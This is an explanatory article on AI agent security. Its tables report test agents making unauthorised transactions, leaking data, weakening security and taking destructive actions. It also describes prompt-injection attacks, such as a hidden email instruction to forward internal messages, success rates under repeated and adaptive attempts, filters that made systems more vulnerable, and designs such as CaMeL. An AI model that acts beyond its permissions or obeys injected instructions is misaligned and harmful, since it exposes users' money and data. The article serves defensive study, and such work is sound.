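A confirmation step makes the user a verifier of the agent's actions. Like other human reviewers, users become less careful when nearly everything they see is fine. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. If it asks about every action, the user may soon approve most requests without reading them and catch only five of the ten. If it asks only about the 50 riskiest actions, and eight of the harmful ones are among them, an attentive user might catch seven. Three harmful actions would then get through instead of five, with far fewer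 interruptions.

Software can require approval for every action of a certain kind, such as payments. Or the operator can give the model a written policy and let it decide when to ask. OpenAI's confirmation policy, for example, instructs the model to get the user's approval before purchases, certain messages and other consequential actions.

OpenAI tested models with and without this policy in realistic workplace programs for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The table shows the percentage of each kind of bad outcome.

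| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
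| Disrupted service | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

OpenAI designed the tests to be adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary office work. Every task could still be completed safely.

The policy more than halved the overall rate for Sol, mainly because Sol made far fewer unauthorised transactions. It helped Astra much less. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it.

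Astra's data leaks did not fall. They rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is too small a change to suggest that the policy made leaks more common. One possible reason the policy didn't help is that it is easy to recognise that a purchase needs approval, while a leak can look like an ordinary step in a task. For example, if a model doesn't detect that a spreadsheet's second sheet lists salaries, it has no reason to request approval before emailing the file.

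Permissions also change over time, which matters most for agents that run continuously. OpenAI's Dots, which use GPT-6 Astra, handle recurring work through email, messaging and other connected services. In one test, OpenAI changed the situation halfway through a task, for example by withdrawing a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change was explicit.

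The agents did less well when they had to work out the limits of each task in a series. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations had severe consequences. A confirmation policy is little help here, because an agent that wrongly assumes an earlier permission still applies will not ask for a new one.

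### Instructions hidden in ordinary content

Unlike the accidents at Replit and PocketOS, a prompt injection attack involves an attacker, who places instructions in content that an agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker, and an agent asked to summarise the inbox may follow them. In OpenAI's example, an agent helping someone plan a holiday might read a malicious comment on a rental listing and recommend the wrong place or give away the user's credit card details.

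Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer's name, it can send the command and the name to the database separately. The database then treats whatever the customer typed as a name, even if it looks like a command.

A language model has no such separation. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved page all become tokens in one sequence, and the model computes the next token from all of them. Special markers indicate where each part begins, and developers train models to follow the operator and user rather than a web page. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

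Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would make it much less useful, because people ask agents to follow recipes, installation guides and the steps in a bug report. The model has to identify which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers write theirs to look as if they do. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

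Better training has nevertheless made models much more resistant to attack. In OpenAI's own tests, which use an automated attacker called GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also trains its models with GPT-Red, so they may do worse against other kinds of attack.

### How small failure rates add up

An attacker can try many times and needs only one success, so the formula for pass@k also applies to attacks. If the attempts are independent, a 1% success rate per attempt gives a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. At the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's test, an attacker who emailed 1,000 agents would have an 88% chance of succeeding with at least one.

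In practice the attempts are not independent, because some tasks and models resist far more attacks than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. Repetition still raised the attackers' success rate considerably, though by less than the formula predicts.

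The most widely reported measurements come from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions where people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition, which also involved staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. For its benchmark, Gray Swan selected about 1,800 attacks, mainly ones that worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or transfer money. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

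| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Anthropic and OpenAI used slightly different sets of attacks, so small differences between their figures mean little. The models also had different safeguards. Anthropic's figures for its own models include requests that a safety filter passed to an older Claude model. Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest model in its series, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

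A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. Opus 5's published rate for 15 attempts was 2.0% at release and 4.8% on the later version of the benchmark, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also changed how it handled filtered requests in the meantime, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

### Attackers that adapt

Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures, to imitate a more determined attacker. Anthropic tested the strongest version on the same 40 coding scenarios it had trained on, with 200 attempts at each.

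| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts, no filter | Scenarios with a success, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios with a success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The filter checks the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. For Fable 5.1, it stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. A filter that stops most attempts may therefore give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

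Real attackers usually have a harder job because they don't know exactly how their target works, and hundreds of attempts may attract attention. Anthropic therefore treats this as a stress test and does not expect such rates in normal use.

All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's result came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter meant to prevent misuse of Fable 5.1 for hacking passed about 64% of its requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter thus made the system more vulnerable to these attacks, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

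Results were much better for agents that use a web browser. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, in ten of 110 scenarios. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the filter on incoming text with a second check that can block dangerous tool calls. However, these attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to the newer model or to auto mode.

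OpenAI also found no successful attacks in an automated test of Dots. It gave them 100 simulated inboxes, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks, for a total of 16,600 attacks. Attacks in the same inbox are not independent, so it is safer to count 100 tests than 16,600. By the earlier calculation for tests without a failure, this result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 3% of such inboxes. In another test, the attacker revised its emails after each failed attempt and did not succeed in 2,638 attempts.

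Human testers did find weaknesses by impersonating coworkers, shopping sites and other agents, and OpenAI strengthened the confirmation policy in response. OpenAI acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain but says that exploiting them usually takes a lot of preparation, plus either advanced techniques or a user who has given the agent very broad permission.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

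Training and filters make an agent less likely to follow an injected instruction. Some designs instead limit what the instruction can do if the agent follows it. One of the best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model plans actions without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no access to tools.

Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to refund the customer who sent the latest email. The system would work as follows:

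1. The planning model reads the employee's request and writes a short program. The program opens the email, extracts the order number and the number of lamps returned, calculates the refund and pays it to the card used for the order.
2. Ordinary software starts the program and opens the email.
3. The reading model receives the email and returns the two numbers.
4. The software calculates the refund, checks that the shop's rules allow the payment, and makes it.

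If the email also contains an instruction to send the shop's customer list to a stranger, the list is not sent, because the program has no step for sending it. The reading model might be misled, but it can only return values for the program to use. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks how information moves through an agent and aims to block prompt injection with fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

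Systems with several agents need an extra precaution, because one agent might copy untrusted text into its instructions to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL so that no untrusted text can enter the instructions any planning model receives. The user's request and other trusted information therefore determine every action the agents could take.

Untrusted text can still influence which of those actions they take, which the paper calls "branch steering". Suppose the shop's program pays at once if a lamp arrived damaged and otherwise asks for a photograph. A customer can get an immediate payment by writing that the lamp was damaged, even if it wasn't. CaMeL guarantees that the email cannot add a new step to the program, but not that the email is true or that the program is right. If the planning model leaves out the discount, the software will pay too much.

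This protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

Some requests don't fit the design. If an employee asks an agent to "do whatever Anna's email says", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email, and reading it would remove the protection. The agent could instead show the employee the actions requested in the email and carry out only those the employee approves.
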